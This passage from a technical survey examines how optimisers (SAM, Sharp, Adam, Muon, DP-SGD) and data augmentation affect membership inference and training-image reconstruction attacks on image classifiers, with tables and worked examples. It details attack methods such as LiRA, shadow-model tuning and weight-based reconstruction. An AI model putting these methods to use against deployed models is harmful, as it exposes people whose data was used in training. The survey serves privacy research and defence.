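The two tabular datasets, Purchase-100 and Texas-100, add little support for the paradox. On Purchase-100, the best single-query attack was 66.3% accurate against SGD and 66.6% against SAM, a difference smaller than the variation between runs, and SAM did not improve test accuracy. Offline LiRA found 0.1% of members at 0.1% FPR with either optimiser, which is no better than guessing.

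On Texas-100, attack accuracy rose from 64.1% with SGD to 67.4% with SAM, but ordinary overfitting could explain the increase. In the run with detailed results, SAM raised training accuracy from 78.3% to 81.2% but test accuracy only from 50.8% to 51.3%, so the generalisation gap grew.

### ASAM, GSAM and an optimiser that seeks sharp minima

If SAM leaks more because it seeks flat minima, related optimisers should also leak more. Kim and colleagues tested two, Adaptive SAM (ASAM) and GSAM. ASAM adjusts the perturbation to the scale of the weights, because multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves a ReLU network's function unchanged but greatly changes the range of functions covered by a ball of fixed radius around the weights. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) explains that SAM does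 not always favour flat minima, so GSAM minimises both the perturbed loss and the difference between the perturbed and ordinary losses.

Kim and colleagues also built an optimiser called Sharp, which does the reverse of SAM:

min over w of [ L(w) − β · max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) ]

The expression in brackets equals (1 − β) · L(w) minus β times the sharpness. With β = 0.68, the value they chose for CIFAR, the objective weights the training loss by 0.32 and rewards sharpness with a weight of 0.68. On CIFAR-100, the trace of the Hessian was 1,557, about five times the value for SGD.

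The attack columns show the accuracy of the confidence attack.

| Optimiser | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack | CIFAR-100 test accuracy | CIFAR-100 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 96.0% | 59.4% | 80.3% | 77.2% |
| ASAM | 96.7% | 61.4% | 81.8% | 79.2% |
| GSAM | 96.6% | 61.5% | 82.2% | 79.2% |
| Sharp | 92.9% | 52.9% | 76.1% | 59.7% |

ASAM and GSAM behave almost exactly like SAM. Sharp lowers test accuracy by three or four points but greatly reduces leakage, which looks like strong evidence that flatness itself causes leakage.

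But Sharp also fits the training data less closely, and that alone would weaken the attacks. The 2023 version tested an equivalent objective under another name and reported training accuracy. Its CIFAR-100 results, converted to the same β, were as follows:

| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Best single-query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 99.98% | 80.3% | 77.0% |
| Sharp, β = 0.63 | 96.4% | 76.5% | 62.2% |
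| Sharp, β = 0.68 | 93.2% | 76.1% | 59.7% |
| Sharp, β = 0.75 | 89.6% | 74.4% | 58.4% |
| Sharp, β = 0.83 | 76.4% | 67.0% | 54.3% |
| Adversarial regularisation | 89.4% | 72.2% | 58.4% |

At β = 0.68, the classifier misclassifies about 7% of its training images. Its generalisation gap is 0.171 and the attack's advantage is 0.194, so the attack does little better than guessing membership from whether the prediction is correct. For the classifier trained with plain SGD, the advantage is 2.7 times the gap.

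Adversarial regularisation (last row) trains the classifier against a simulated attacker and does not seek sharp minima, yet it leaks as much as Sharp with β = 0.75 at nearly the same training accuracy. This isn't a clean control, because these are single runs and adversarial regularisation is itself a privacy defence. A better control would be to stop SGD at 93% training accuracy and attack that model. Until someone does this, Sharp is weak evidence about flatness, because its incomplete fit may account for most of its effect. SAM is a better test, since on CIFAR it fits the training data as closely as SGD.

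### Memorisation and influence

Kim and colleagues looked for an explanation in the images that benefit from SAM. They used two scores. The memorisation score of a training image is the change in the chance of classifying it correctly when it joins the training set:

mem(i) = Pr(correct on i, trained with i) − Pr(correct on i, trained without i)

The influence score of training image i on test image j is the same difference, measured on j:

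infl(i, j) = Pr(correct on j, trained with i) − Pr(correct on j, trained without i)

A photograph of a white tiger would have a memorisation score of 0.8 if every network trained on it labelled it correctly, but only one in five trained without it did. It might also have a high influence on a similar white tiger in the test set. An ordinary orange tiger would score close to zero on both measures, because the network can learn the same thing from hundreds of other pictures.

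In the 2023 version, the researchers used influence scores for CIFAR-100 that Vitaly Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang had estimated by training 4,000 networks with SGD. For each test image, they divided the influence of each of the 500 training images in its class by their total influence, then computed the entropy of these shares. Low entropy means a few training images account for most of the influence. When the researchers sorted the test images into five groups by entropy, SAM's gain in accuracy over SGD was largest in the group with the lowest entropy and almost zero in the group where no single training image mattered.

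SAM therefore gains accuracy mainly on unusual images that resemble a few training images. The memorisation scores came from networks trained with SGD, so they don't yet show that SAM memorises more. The 2026 version compares the scores under both optimisers. Kim and colleagues report that SAM has higher memorisation scores and that SGD relies more on features shared by most of a class.

About 58% of the test images stayed in the same group when the researchers recomputed the scores for SAM, compared with about 24% expected by chance. The number of images that no single training image influenced fell from 2,153 under SGD to 1,856 under SAM. Memorisation therefore depends on both the image and how the network was trained.

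Averaged over the whole training set, the memorisation score defined above is roughly the generalisation gap, because accuracy on images left out of training is close to test accuracy. SAM has the smaller gap, so its average score should be lower. SAM's higher scores could still be explained if they occur only among some of the images, or if they measure the probability of the correct label instead of whether the prediction is correct. Either explanation would fit the attack results, since LiRA depends on confidence and finds mainly unusual images.

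In the 2026 paper's linear model, relying on rare features can raise accuracy. Each image is from a majority subgroup, from a minority subgroup, or pure noise. A feature shared by minority images pushes them towards the right label with strength A, while the majority's main feature pushes them towards the wrong label with a strength B that varies from image to image. The model classifies a new minority image correctly if A exceeds B, so increasing A improves accuracy on the minority. Whatever the value of A, the model is almost always right on new majority images and right half the time on noise images.

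*Why Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Generalize Better Than SGD?* (2023) seems to support the opposite conclusion, since it proves, for a simplified network, that SAM memorises less noise than SGD. Both theories can be right if SAM learns more than SGD from features that a few images share and less from details unique to one image. In that case, SAM would expose members of small subgroups more and one-off images less. The overall TPR combines these groups, so testing this would require separate attack results for each.

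### Why less variance among non-members helps the attacker

Kim and colleagues link SAM's leakage to the model's confidence on images outside the training set, which varies less under SAM. They prove that this smaller variation helps the attacker in a linear model, where an image x gets the score w · x.

If the model has more weights than training images, many different weight vectors fit the training set perfectly. Each gives every member exactly its required score, so the choice of optimiser can change only the scores of non-members. The researchers represent SAM as a small sharpness penalty on the choice of weights, and show that this penalty reduces the variance of non-member scores.

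A toy model with two weights, w₁ for a common feature and w₂ for a rare one, shows how such a penalty can work. One training image has the value 1 on both features and must receive a score of 3, so w₁ + w₂ = 3. In other images, the rare feature is absent and the common feature varies around zero with a standard deviation of 4/3, so their scores have a standard deviation of 4/3 · w₁.

Starting from zero weights, plain gradient descent finds the shortest weight vector that fits the training data, which is the one that minimises w₁² + w₂². Here that vector is (1.5, 1.5), so non-member scores have a standard deviation of 2.

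A small change in w₁ affects the scores of all images, while a change in w₂ affects only one, so a sharpness penalty should weigh more heavily on w₁. Suppose the penalty changes the objective to (5/3) · w₁² + w₂². The solution becomes (1.125, 1.875), and the standard deviation falls to 1.5. The training image still scores 3, but more of its score now comes from the rare feature.

In the theorem, non-member scores follow a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ, and the best attack flags an image if the size of its score, ignoring the sign, is at least t. The false-positive rate is

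FPR(t) = 2 · (1 − Φ(t/σ))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. At t = 3, the FPR is 13.4% for σ = 2 and 4.6% for σ = 1.5. The attack finds the member in both cases. The same holds for every positive threshold: a smaller σ lowers the FPR and leaves the TPR unchanged, so the whole ROC curve improves.

The attacker can also hold the FPR constant and lower the threshold. For an FPR of 5%, the threshold is 1.96σ, which is 3.92 when σ = 2 and 2.94 when σ = 1.5. The attack therefore misses a member with a score of 3 when σ = 2 but finds it when σ = 1.5.

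### How well the argument fits real classifiers

The theorem gets the shift towards rare features from the added penalty, and SAM's own steps would not produce it in ordinary linear regression with squared loss. Every gradient there is a weighted sum of the training images, so if SAM and SGD both start from zero and reach a perfect fit, they end at the same weights, the shortest vector that fits the data perfectly. The theorem therefore explains SAM's leakage only if the penalty is a good description of what SAM does in a deep network. The penalty must also be small, and it is unclear whether ρ = 0.1 is small in this sense for a network with millions of weights.

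The assumption that member scores stay fixed is also doubtful. No finite score minimises cross-entropy, so training can keep raising the network's confidence on members after it has classified them all correctly. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding The Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, find that SAM counteracts overconfidence by implicitly increasing the entropy of the predicted probabilities. If this also lowers members' scores, the attacker loses part of the gain. In the example, suppose SAM reduced the member's score from 3 to 2.25 and σ from 2 to 1.5. The FPR at the member's score would stay at 13.4%, so the attacker would gain nothing. Leakage rises only if the spread of non-member scores shrinks proportionally more than members' scores do.

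Real non-members also score above zero on average, because a classifier with 96% test accuracy gives most of them high scores. Better generalisation should move these scores closer to those of members, making the attack harder, which is why SAM is usually expected to leak less. The theorem leaves out this effect, so it can't be used to predict whether SAM leaks more or less overall. In the measured attacks on CIFAR, SAM leaks more than SGD. The reduction in variance is a plausible cause, but the theorem doesn't establish that it is the main one.

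### Other experiments with SAM

Other researchers have found smaller or opposite effects. In *The Impact of Generalization Techniques on the Interplay Among Privacy, Utility*, Hassanpour, Zarei and colleagues (2024) added six changes cumulatively to a baseline training recipe, the last of which was a form of SAM. Adding it raised the best attack's AUC from 0.63 to 0.65 on CIFAR-10 and left it at 0.66 on CIFAR-100, while test accuracy rose by about 0.7 points on both. When SAM was the only change to the CIFAR-10 baseline, test accuracy rose from 71.1% to 72.8% and the AUC stayed at 0.55.

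These results are compatible with those of Kim and colleagues. Hassanpour and colleagues stopped training early to prevent overfitting, and the final CIFAR-10 gap was only 0.26 points. The variance argument requires a perfect fit, so it doesn't apply to such a model. They also used a smaller radius, 0.05 on CIFAR-10 and 0.03 on CIFAR-100. Their attacks used at most one shadow model, and they reported only AUC, which doesn't always reflect changes at low false-positive rates.

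*Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* reports that SAM gives stronger resistance to membership inference, but the task is machine unlearning, which tries to remove the effect of chosen images from a trained model. The result therefore depends on how well the model forgets those images. SAM could make them easier to remove and still expose the images that remain.

The most direct conflict comes from Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Dynamics of Membership Privacy in Deep Learning*. They trained a 28-layer WideResNet on CIFAR-10 for 160 epochs with each optimiser, keeping all other settings the same. Every ten epochs they ran LiRA with 20 shadow models and calculated each image's TPR and FPR across the models. They counted an image as highly vulnerable if its TPR was at least two-thirds and its FPR was below one-third.

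At most 2.7% of the images with low TPR and FPR became highly vulnerable between one measurement and the next with SGD, compared with 0.9% with SAM. At the end of training, most images in the SAM models had a TPR close to their FPR, so the attack did little better than guessing on them, while many images in the SGD models were highly vulnerable. Chen and colleagues conclude that SAM suppresses the memorisation of individual images.

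Their measurements are coarse, however. With 20 models, each image is in the training data of about ten, so the TPR for an image can change only in steps of about ten percentage points. The rates also don't measure attack performance at an FPR of 0.1%. The peak depends heavily on the training set-up. In their longer runs with another optimiser, AdamW, the same network reached 13.9% on CIFAR-10. That change in the peak is larger than the difference between SGD and SAM, although they describe AdamW's effect as similar to SGD's.

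Kim and colleagues have the stronger evidence for fully trained CIFAR classifiers, because they found the increase with three network designs and several attacks, including at 0.1% FPR. The conflict remains unexplained, partly because Chen and colleagues used a narrower network with far fewer weights and reported neither SAM's radius nor the test accuracies. The radius could matter a great deal. Kim and colleagues said in 2023 that their finding held for a reasonably small ball around the weights, and a very large ball would prevent the network from fitting its training data. Training both networks with several radii, and attacking each with the same shadow models, would show whether the radius or the network's size accounts for the difference.

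## SGD with momentum, Adam, Muon and noisy SGD

Classifiers trained with SAM leaked more than those trained with SGD in Kim and colleagues' tests. SAM computes its gradient at a shifted point, whereas momentum, Adam and Muon use the ordinary gradient but turn it into a step in different ways. Choosing between momentum, Adam and Muon may change how much the target classifier leaks, and an attack may be weaker if its shadow models are trained with a different optimiser from the target's. Even if two optimisers led to equal leakage, they could produce scores on different scales, and an attacker who guessed the wrong one would then compare the target's score with the wrong distributions.

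### How the optimisers differ

SGD with momentum steps along a running sum v of past gradients:

v ← β · v + ∇L(w), then w ← w − η · v

With the usual momentum coefficient β = 0.9, a constant gradient builds up to ten times its size, while gradients that keep changing sign mostly cancel.

Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. A weight with a steady gradient of 0.001 therefore moves about as far as one with a steady gradient of 1.

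Muon, introduced in 2024, applies a similar idea to whole weight matrices. It averages a layer's gradients with momentum, then sets all the singular values of the result to about 1. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts in different directions. If one direction has a value of 5 and another 0.1, Muon gives both about the same weight in the step.

### Changing the optimiser and guessing it wrongly

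Shi, Ouyang and Wang tested both questions in *Learning-Based Difficulty Calibration for Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks*. Their attack needs two shadow models. One measures how hard each image is, and the other supplies examples for training a small attack classifier. This classifier takes as input the target model's loss on the image, the difference between that loss and the first shadow model's loss, and the label. They trained target VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10 with SGD, SGD with momentum and Adam, and attacked each target using shadow models trained with each of the three optimizers.

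The target's optimiser made no significant difference to the attack's success. For every target, the attack had its highest TPR when the shadow model used the same optimiser. When the attacker had to guess the target's optimiser, SGD with momentum was the best choice for the shadow model.

A small effect could have gone unnoticed. In the main test on this network, the attack found 1.6% of members at 0.1% FPR, which corresponds to about 12 false positives among 12,500 non-members. The network was also heavily overfitted, with 97.6% training accuracy and 71.7% test accuracy, so the result may not hold for better classifiers.

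Carlini and colleagues ran the same comparison with LiRA on a much larger network, a 28-layer WideResNet. They used 64 shadow models for each attack and measured TPR at 0.1% FPR. The developer's and attacker's choices among the same three optimisers had minimal impact on the attack's success, although the attack again worked best when the attacker guessed the developer's optimiser correctly. A wrong guess about the data augmentation weakened the attack more than a wrong guess about the optimiser or the architecture.

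### Shadow models with the wrong settings

An attacker who knows the optimiser may still not know the learning rate, the batch size or the number of epochs (passes through the training data). *ImpMIA* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this weakens the attack. The target ResNet-18 networks were trained with SGD for 400 epochs, at a batch size of 100 and a learning rate of 0.1. The mismatched shadow models were trained for 100 epochs, at a batch size of 200, a learning rate of 0.01 and ten times the weight decay.

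On CINIC-10, LiRA's TPR at 0.01% FPR fell from 7.59% to 5.81%, a relative loss of 23%. With no false positives, it fell from 5.03% to 3.47%. RMIA's TPR at 0.01% FPR rose from 0.24% to 0.92%, and it is hard to see why wrong settings would help. With 25,000 non-members, an FPR of 0.01% allows only two or three false positives per target, so these rates are noisy even when averaged over five targets.

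Pradhan, Tobaben and colleagues (2025) report a much larger drop in attack success in *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks*. They fine-tuned pretrained networks with Adam on 50 or 100 images per class from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. At 0.1% FPR, an attacker who tuned each shadow model's batch size and learning rate for test accuracy achieved on average only 25% of the TPR of an attacker who knew the target's settings.

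In the first LiRA example, the target score is 5.29 and the IN and OUT means are 6 and 3. If the shadow models are overconfident and both means are 2 higher, the likelihood ratio falls from 3.8 to 0.04, and a probable member looks like a non-member. Moving the threshold does not correct this, because the size of the error depends on each image's means and variances. Tuning every shadow model separately may make the problem worse by mixing models with different confidence levels in the same fitted distribution.

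Pradhan and colleagues' remedy is to choose settings that reproduce the target's outputs instead of its accuracy:

1. Tune the settings on several shadow datasets to get a list of candidates.
2. Train at least one shadow model with each candidate.
3. Run the shadow model's training images through both the target and the shadow model, and fit a Gaussian to each set of scores.
4. Keep the candidate whose Gaussian is closest to the target's, and use it for all the shadow models.

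The distance is the KL divergence between the target's Gaussian (T) and the shadow model's (S):

KL = ½ · [(μ_S − μ_T)²/σ²_S + σ²_T/σ²_S − log(σ²_T/σ²_S) − 1]

Suppose the target's scores have mean 5 and variance 4. A candidate with mean 5.5 and the same variance is at a distance of 0.03, and one with mean 8 is at 1.13. The attacker picks the first even if the second is more accurate.

With this method, Pradhan and colleagues recovered nearly all of the lost TPR using only 16 candidates with one shadow model each. If tuning takes 20 trials, an attack with 128 shadow models requires training 447 models in total, compared with 2,560 when the attacker tunes every shadow model for accuracy. A developer therefore gains little by keeping these settings secret.

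A mismatch in architecture weakened the attack more. When the shadow models used a different pretrained network from the target, the TPR at 0.1% FPR fell by nearly 93%. Carlini and colleagues saw a drop of only a fifth when they swapped one ResNet for another, but Pradhan and colleagues' two main networks were a ResNet and a vision transformer, which have much less in common.

### Settings that look like optimiser effects

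Switching optimisers usually changes other things too, such as the step size. Adding momentum of 0.9 without lowering the learning rate makes steps ten times as long when the gradient is steady. In Adam, the learning rate sets roughly how far each weight moves, while in SGD it multiplies the gradient. Comparing optimisers at equal learning rates is therefore unfair, as is comparing them at equal epochs if one fits the training data sooner.

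These settings affect leakage by themselves. *Exploring Machine Learning Privacy/Utility trade-off from a hyperparameters Lens* (2023) reports that attacks were generally less successful against models trained with smaller learning rates, probably because smaller steps over the same number of epochs fit the training images less closely.

Training length can affect membership inference even when accuracy barely changes. In *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models* (2018), training an MNIST classifier for 10,000 epochs instead of 1,000 raised training accuracy from 97% to 99% and test accuracy from 96% to 98%, so the generalisation gap stayed at one point. But the attack's precision rose from 72.3% to 93.4%, and its TPR from 6.1% to 73.9%. The precision and TPR figures cover only the records that the attack had selected as vulnerable (28 in the shorter run and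 16 in the longer one), not the whole training set.

*Quantifying Privacy Risks of Prompts in Visual Prompt Learning* (2023) tested attacks on visual prompts, which are learned changes to the input of a fixed pretrained network. The attacks generally improved with longer training but levelled off after about 500 epochs, when overfitting also stopped growing.

Doubling the batch size from 100 to 200 halves each image's contribution to the average gradient, but it also halves the number of steps per epoch. Unless the developer adjusts the learning rate or the number of epochs, a larger batch can seem to improve privacy only because the model has trained less.

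Chen, Wang and colleagues' AdamW results are ambiguous in the same way, since those runs were also longer than the SGD runs. The null results of Carlini and colleagues and of Shi and colleagues are also uncertain, because a difference in learning rate can hide an optimiser effect as easily as it can create one. A cleaner test would tune each optimiser separately, train all the models to the same training loss, and attack each model with shadow models trained the same way.

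### Reconstructing images from the weights

*Which Optimizer Leaks Most?* (Habani, Refael and Lindenbaum, October 2026) did find large differences between optimisers, but with a different attack. That attack reconstructed training images from a network's weights, without querying the network or having any candidate images.

The attack exploits what happens after a network has classified every training image correctly. It can still lower the cross-entropy loss by scaling up its weights, and for some kinds of network the weights approach a solution, at least a local one, of

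minimise ½ · ‖w‖² subject to margin(i) ≥ 1 for every training image i

The margin is the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit. The measure of the size ‖w‖ depends on the optimiser. For SGD it is the ordinary Euclidean length, for Muon the largest singular value of any layer, and for Adam the largest absolute value of any single weight. The results for Adam and Muon apply to idealised versions of these optimisers.

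If a linear classifier with two weights must give a score of at least 1 to a single training image with pixel values (3, 1), the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm is (0.3, 0.1). These weights are proportional to the pixel values, so anyone who sees them can recover the image except for its brightness. The solution with the smallest maximum weight is (0.25, 0.25), which shows only that both pixels are positive.

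In a deep network trained with SGD, the corresponding condition is

w = Σᵢ λᵢ · gᵢ

where gᵢ is the gradient of image i's margin with respect to the weights. The coefficient λᵢ is never negative, and it is zero unless the image has the smallest margin. The attacker knows w and searches for images and coefficients that reproduce it. This condition uses the relative sizes of all the weights. Muon's condition typically depends on only 1,998 numbers for a layer of 1,000 by 1,000 weights. Adam's depends on which weights have the largest absolute value and on their signs, but not on the relative sizes of the weights.

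Habani and colleagues tested networks with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, each trained on 500 images. They scored the reconstructions by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images, and counted those scoring above 0.4 as recognisable. The table gives the mean score of the 30 best reconstructions.

| Task | Muon | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, odd or even digit | 0.431 | 0.346 | 0.249 |
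| CIFAR-10, vehicle or animal | 0.551 | 0.229 | 0.138 |
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | 0.534 | 0.383 | 0.207 |

SGD's condition contains the most information about the weights, but networks trained with Muon gave the clearest images. Habani and colleagues attribute this to faster convergence. The condition holds only in the limit of long training, and Muon and Adam reached a training loss of about 10⁻⁷ within 10,000 steps, while SGD needed a million.

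Muon's lead is therefore partly an effect of training length. When the researchers trained all the networks to a loss below 10⁻⁸, SGD scored 0.623 and Muon 0.698 with 100 training images. With 500 images, the gap remained wide, at 0.234 and 0.613. In a network with hidden layers of 1,000, 500 and 100 units, SGD and Muon scored almost the same, at 0.417 and 0.423. Adam stayed far behind in every case. In the main tests, the "Muon" networks used SGD for their first and last layers.

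### Why the ranking may differ for logits

An attacker who reads logits already has the image and needs only to decide whether the network trained on it. The ranking of optimizers need not carry over to this attack, as the two-weight classifier shows. The training image scores 1 with either set of weights. A non-member with pixels (1, 3) scores 0.6 with the SGD weights and 1.0 with the Adam weights, so the score separates it from the member only under SGD. A non-member with pixels (3, −1) scores 0.8 with the SGD weights and 0.5 with the Adam weights, so the separation is larger under Adam. How well the weights hide the training image therefore does not determine how the scores of members and non-members compare.

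Reconstruction also recovers only images at or near the smallest margin, which are the training images the network is least confident about. LiRA targets images whose score rises when the network trains on them, and these may be different images. The experiments used small, fully connected networks and a few hundred images, while the LiRA tests that found little difference between SGD and Adam used a large convolutional network. Ranking Muon against the other optimizers would require an attack on the logits of large classifiers trained with Muon.

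The margin condition can also be used for membership inference. ImpMIA (Golbari et al.) starts with a pool of real candidate images, computes gᵢ for each, and solves only for the coefficients λᵢ. A large λᵢ suggests that the image is a member. The attack needs the model's weights and a pool that contains a good part of the training set, but it doesn't need shadow models or knowledge of the training settings.

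The next table shows TPR at 0.01% FPR on CINIC-10.

| What the attacker gets wrong | LiRA | ImpMIA |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.59% | 3.67% |
| Training settings | 5.81% | 3.67% |
| Training settings, data source and share of members | 2.27% | 5.32% |

ImpMIA outperformed the other attacks only when the training settings were wrong, the pool contained many images from another source, and the attacker did not know how many candidates were members. The larger pool may partly explain ImpMIA's increase in the last row. Because ImpMIA uses SGD's Euclidean condition, Habani and colleagues' analysis suggests it may perform worse against networks trained with Adam.

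### Noisy SGD and its bound

Differentially private SGD (DP-SGD) limits leakage by design. Each step has four parts:

1. Compute a separate gradient for every image in the batch.
2. Clip each gradient: if it is longer than a limit C, shorten it to length C.
3. Average the clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise.
4. Take the step with the noisy average.

Clipping limits how far one image can move the weights, and the noise hides its remaining influence. The differential privacy guarantee also covers anything the developer computes from the noisy gradients, so momentum, Adam and Muon can use them too. *Inner Momentum for Differentially Private Muon* (2026) uses noisy gradients in Muon on language tasks.

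The strictest form of the guarantee is pure ε-differential privacy. For any two training sets that differ in one record, the probability of any outcome may differ by a factor of at most e^ε. Applying this to the outcomes "the attack flags the image" and "the attack does not flag it" gives

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR and 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR)

The advantage is greatest when both are equalities, at FPR = 1/(e^ε + 1) and TPR = e^ε/(e^ε + 1). Therefore

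advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1)

At ε = 1 this is about 0.46, or 73% accuracy on a balanced set. The limit is tighter in practice at low false-positive rates, because TPR at 0.1% FPR cannot exceed 0.27%. Flagging an image multiplies the odds that it is a member by at most 2.7, so if 1% of candidates are members, at most 2.7% of flagged images are members.

Gaussian noise cannot give a pure differential privacy guarantee, so the guarantee for DP-SGD adds a small δ, often 10⁻⁵, to the right-hand side of both inequalities. This barely changes the bound on advantage.

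At ε = 8, the formula gives an upper bound of 0.999 on the attacker's advantage, which is almost no guarantee. Yet Pradhan and colleagues found that this setting was enough to defend against all their versions of LiRA. The guarantee has to hold for the worst possible training set and for an attacker who sees every noisy gradient, while a logit attacker sees only the finished model's outputs on ordinary images.

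Shi and colleagues measured the cost in accuracy on a small CIFAR-10 network.

| ε | Model accuracy | Attack AUC | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 64.5% | 0.646 | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 59.4% | 0.560 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 52.6% | 0.529 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 43.7% | 0.524 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 28.9% | 0.513 | 0.1% |

They say that privacy budgets of ε = 100 and ε = 1,000 do not significantly weaken the attack, but at ε = 100 the AUC's margin over random guessing is four-fifths smaller than without noise. The TPRs reveal little about the effect of the noise because they were already close to 0.1% without it.

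Carlini and colleagues found that clipping without noise weakened LiRA considerably, and that with the looser clipping limits, very little noise reduced the attack to chance. Clipping alone still lowered the accuracy of their CIFAR-10 networks substantially, to 84.0% at C = 10 and 61.3% at C = 1.

### The noise in ordinary SGD

Ordinary SGD has randomness of its own, because an attacker who sees a batch's average gradient does not know which other images were in the batch. Leemann, Pawelczyk and Kasneci (2023), in *Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy*, calculated how much protection this gives. Their guarantee limits the attacker's whole ROC curve:

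TPR ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + μ)

A smaller μ means more privacy. At μ = 0.86, the advantage is at most 0.33 and TPR at 0.1% FPR is at most 1.3%.

For one step without added noise, and an image with a typical gradient, μ is about √(d/n), where d is the number of trained weights and n is the batch size. A larger batch makes one image's contribution harder to detect, while each additional weight gives the attacker another number to compare. In theory, more steps raise μ further. But in tests with five steps, Leemann and colleagues found that the attacker gained little, because successive gradients were too similar to provide much new information.

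They fine-tuned only the 650-weight last layer of a pretrained network on CIFAR-10 and needed no added noise for any μ above 0.86. The result does not extend to a network trained in full. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so with a batch of 100 the formula gives a μ of about 330 for a single step, which is too large to rule out any attack. An attack on its logits could still fail, because the bound allows for an attacker who sees the gradients.

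The guarantee is also weaker than differential privacy because it covers only images drawn from the same population as the training data, and it assumes a limit on how unusual their gradients are. An image with an extreme gradient can shift the batch average enough to reveal that the image was used in training. DP-SGD clips gradients to prevent this.

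## Perturbing the training images and labels

DP-SGD greatly reduces accuracy. Developers more often use data augmentation, which can vary the labels as well as the images and usually raises test accuracy. Augmentation also changes how much membership information a classifier leaks, sometimes increasing it.

### What the network learns to fit

The usual augmentation randomly shifts and mirrors each image every time it is used in training. Carlini and colleagues shifted CIFAR-10 images by up to four pixels horizontally and vertically, which, with mirroring, gives 9 × 9 × 2 = 162 versions of each image. If a network makes 100 passes through the data, the chance that it is trained on a given image in its original form at least once is 1 − (161/162)¹⁰⁰, or about 46%. The other versions look much the same, so the network still learns the picture, but training pushes it less towards extreme confidence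 about the exact original.

Other methods change what is in the picture:

- Gaussian noise adds a small random number to every pixel value.
- Cutout blanks out a random square.
- Mixup blends two images and their labels in the same proportions. A blend of 70% cat and 30% dog has the label 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog.
- CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and divides the label according to area.

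In *Membership Inference Attacks via Adversarial Examples*, Jalalzai, Leluc and colleagues (2022) conjecture that a classifier's confidence has local peaks around its training images. If so, augmentation should make these peaks broader and lower.

Two further methods change the label but not the image. With n classes, label smoothing gives the correct class a target of 1 − (n − 1)ε/n and every other class ε/n. For ten classes and ε = 0.2, the targets are 0.82 and 0.02. Cross-entropy is lowest when the outputs match the targets, so training pushes a member's true-class probability towards 0.82 and penalises anything higher. The logit-scaled confidence at 0.82 is only 1.52, whereas ordinary training puts no upper limit on it.

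Label noise sometimes replaces the correct label with a random wrong one. DisturbLabel, one version, makes this choice again each time the image is used in training. If the label is wrong 5% of the time, the average loss is lowest when the model assigns the true class a probability of 0.95.

### Lower confidence with the same ranking

A cap on confidence looks like protection, but an attack depends on how members score relative to non-members. Suppose a training method subtracts 3 from the logit-scaled confidence of every image:

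| Image | True-class probability before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Member A | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Member B | 0.990 | 0.831 |
| Non-member C | 0.980 | 0.709 |
| Non-member D | 0.900 | 0.309 |

The order is the same, so the ROC curve is also the same. An attacker who previously used a threshold of 0.985 now needs one of about 0.75.

Augmentation can have three effects, and only some of them help the developer. It can reduce how much training on an image raises that image's score, which usually also narrows the generalisation gap. It can lower the scores of all images. It can also change how widely non-member scores vary. The next table shows each effect for one image, assuming Gaussian scores across many models and a standard deviation of 1 for the IN scores. The attacker sets the threshold so that the image's score exceeds it in 0.1% of OUT models.

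| Training | IN mean | OUT mean | OUT standard deviation | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6 | 3 | 1 | 46% |
| Training on the image has less effect | 5 | 3 | 1 | 14% |
| All scores are lower | 3 | 0 | 1 | 46% |
| All scores are lower, OUT scores vary less | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 93% |

In the last row, the model is much less confident than an ordinary one and twice as easy to attack.

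### Augmentation for accuracy and for privacy

Kaya and Dumitras (2021), in *When Does Data Augmentation Help With Membership Inference Attacks?*, tested seven methods on three image-classification tasks, using two attacks. They found that augmentation did not reduce the risk when they chose its strength for the best accuracy. Stronger augmentation protected members but lowered accuracy, much as training for less time did. Label smoothing consistently increased the risk.

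*On the Effectiveness of Regularization Against Membership Inference Attacks* (Kaya, Hong and Dumitraş, 2020), an earlier preprint, gives detailed figures for some of the same methods. One of its two attacks thresholds the loss, and the other trains a small classifier on the output probabilities of images whose membership the attacker knows. The table shows the attacks' advantages on CIFAR-100, converted from the relative changes in the paper. In distillation, the developer trains another network on the same images, then uses its softened outputs as labels for the target model.

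| Method | Accuracy on new images | Loss threshold | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 57.3% | 0.689 | 0.499 |
| Random cropping, best accuracy | 59.2% | 0.519 | 0.400 |
| Random cropping, strong | 54.8% | 0.139 | 0.062 |
| Distillation, best accuracy | 59.1% | 0.425 | 0.618 |
| Distillation, strong | 54.9% | 0.216 | 0.003 |
| Label smoothing, best accuracy | 60.7% | 0.467 | 0.792 |

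Random cropping at its most accurate setting lowered both advantages by a quarter or less, without reducing accuracy. Strong cropping lowered them by 80% and 88%, but it also lowered accuracy by 2.5 points.

Label smoothing weakened one attack and greatly strengthened the other. Kaya and colleagues suggest that the network overfits the smoothed labels and so spreads the leftover probability more evenly for members than for non-members. With the targets of 0.82 and 0.02, a member might get 0.82 for the correct class and 0.02 for each of the other nine. A non-member might also get 0.82 for the correct class, but 0.10 for one wrong class and 0.01 for each of the other eight. Both have the same loss, maximum class probability and logit-scaled confidence, but a classifier that takes all ten probabilities as input can distinguish them. An attack on the logit margin could too, because the margin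 is 3.71 for the member and 2.10 for the non-member.

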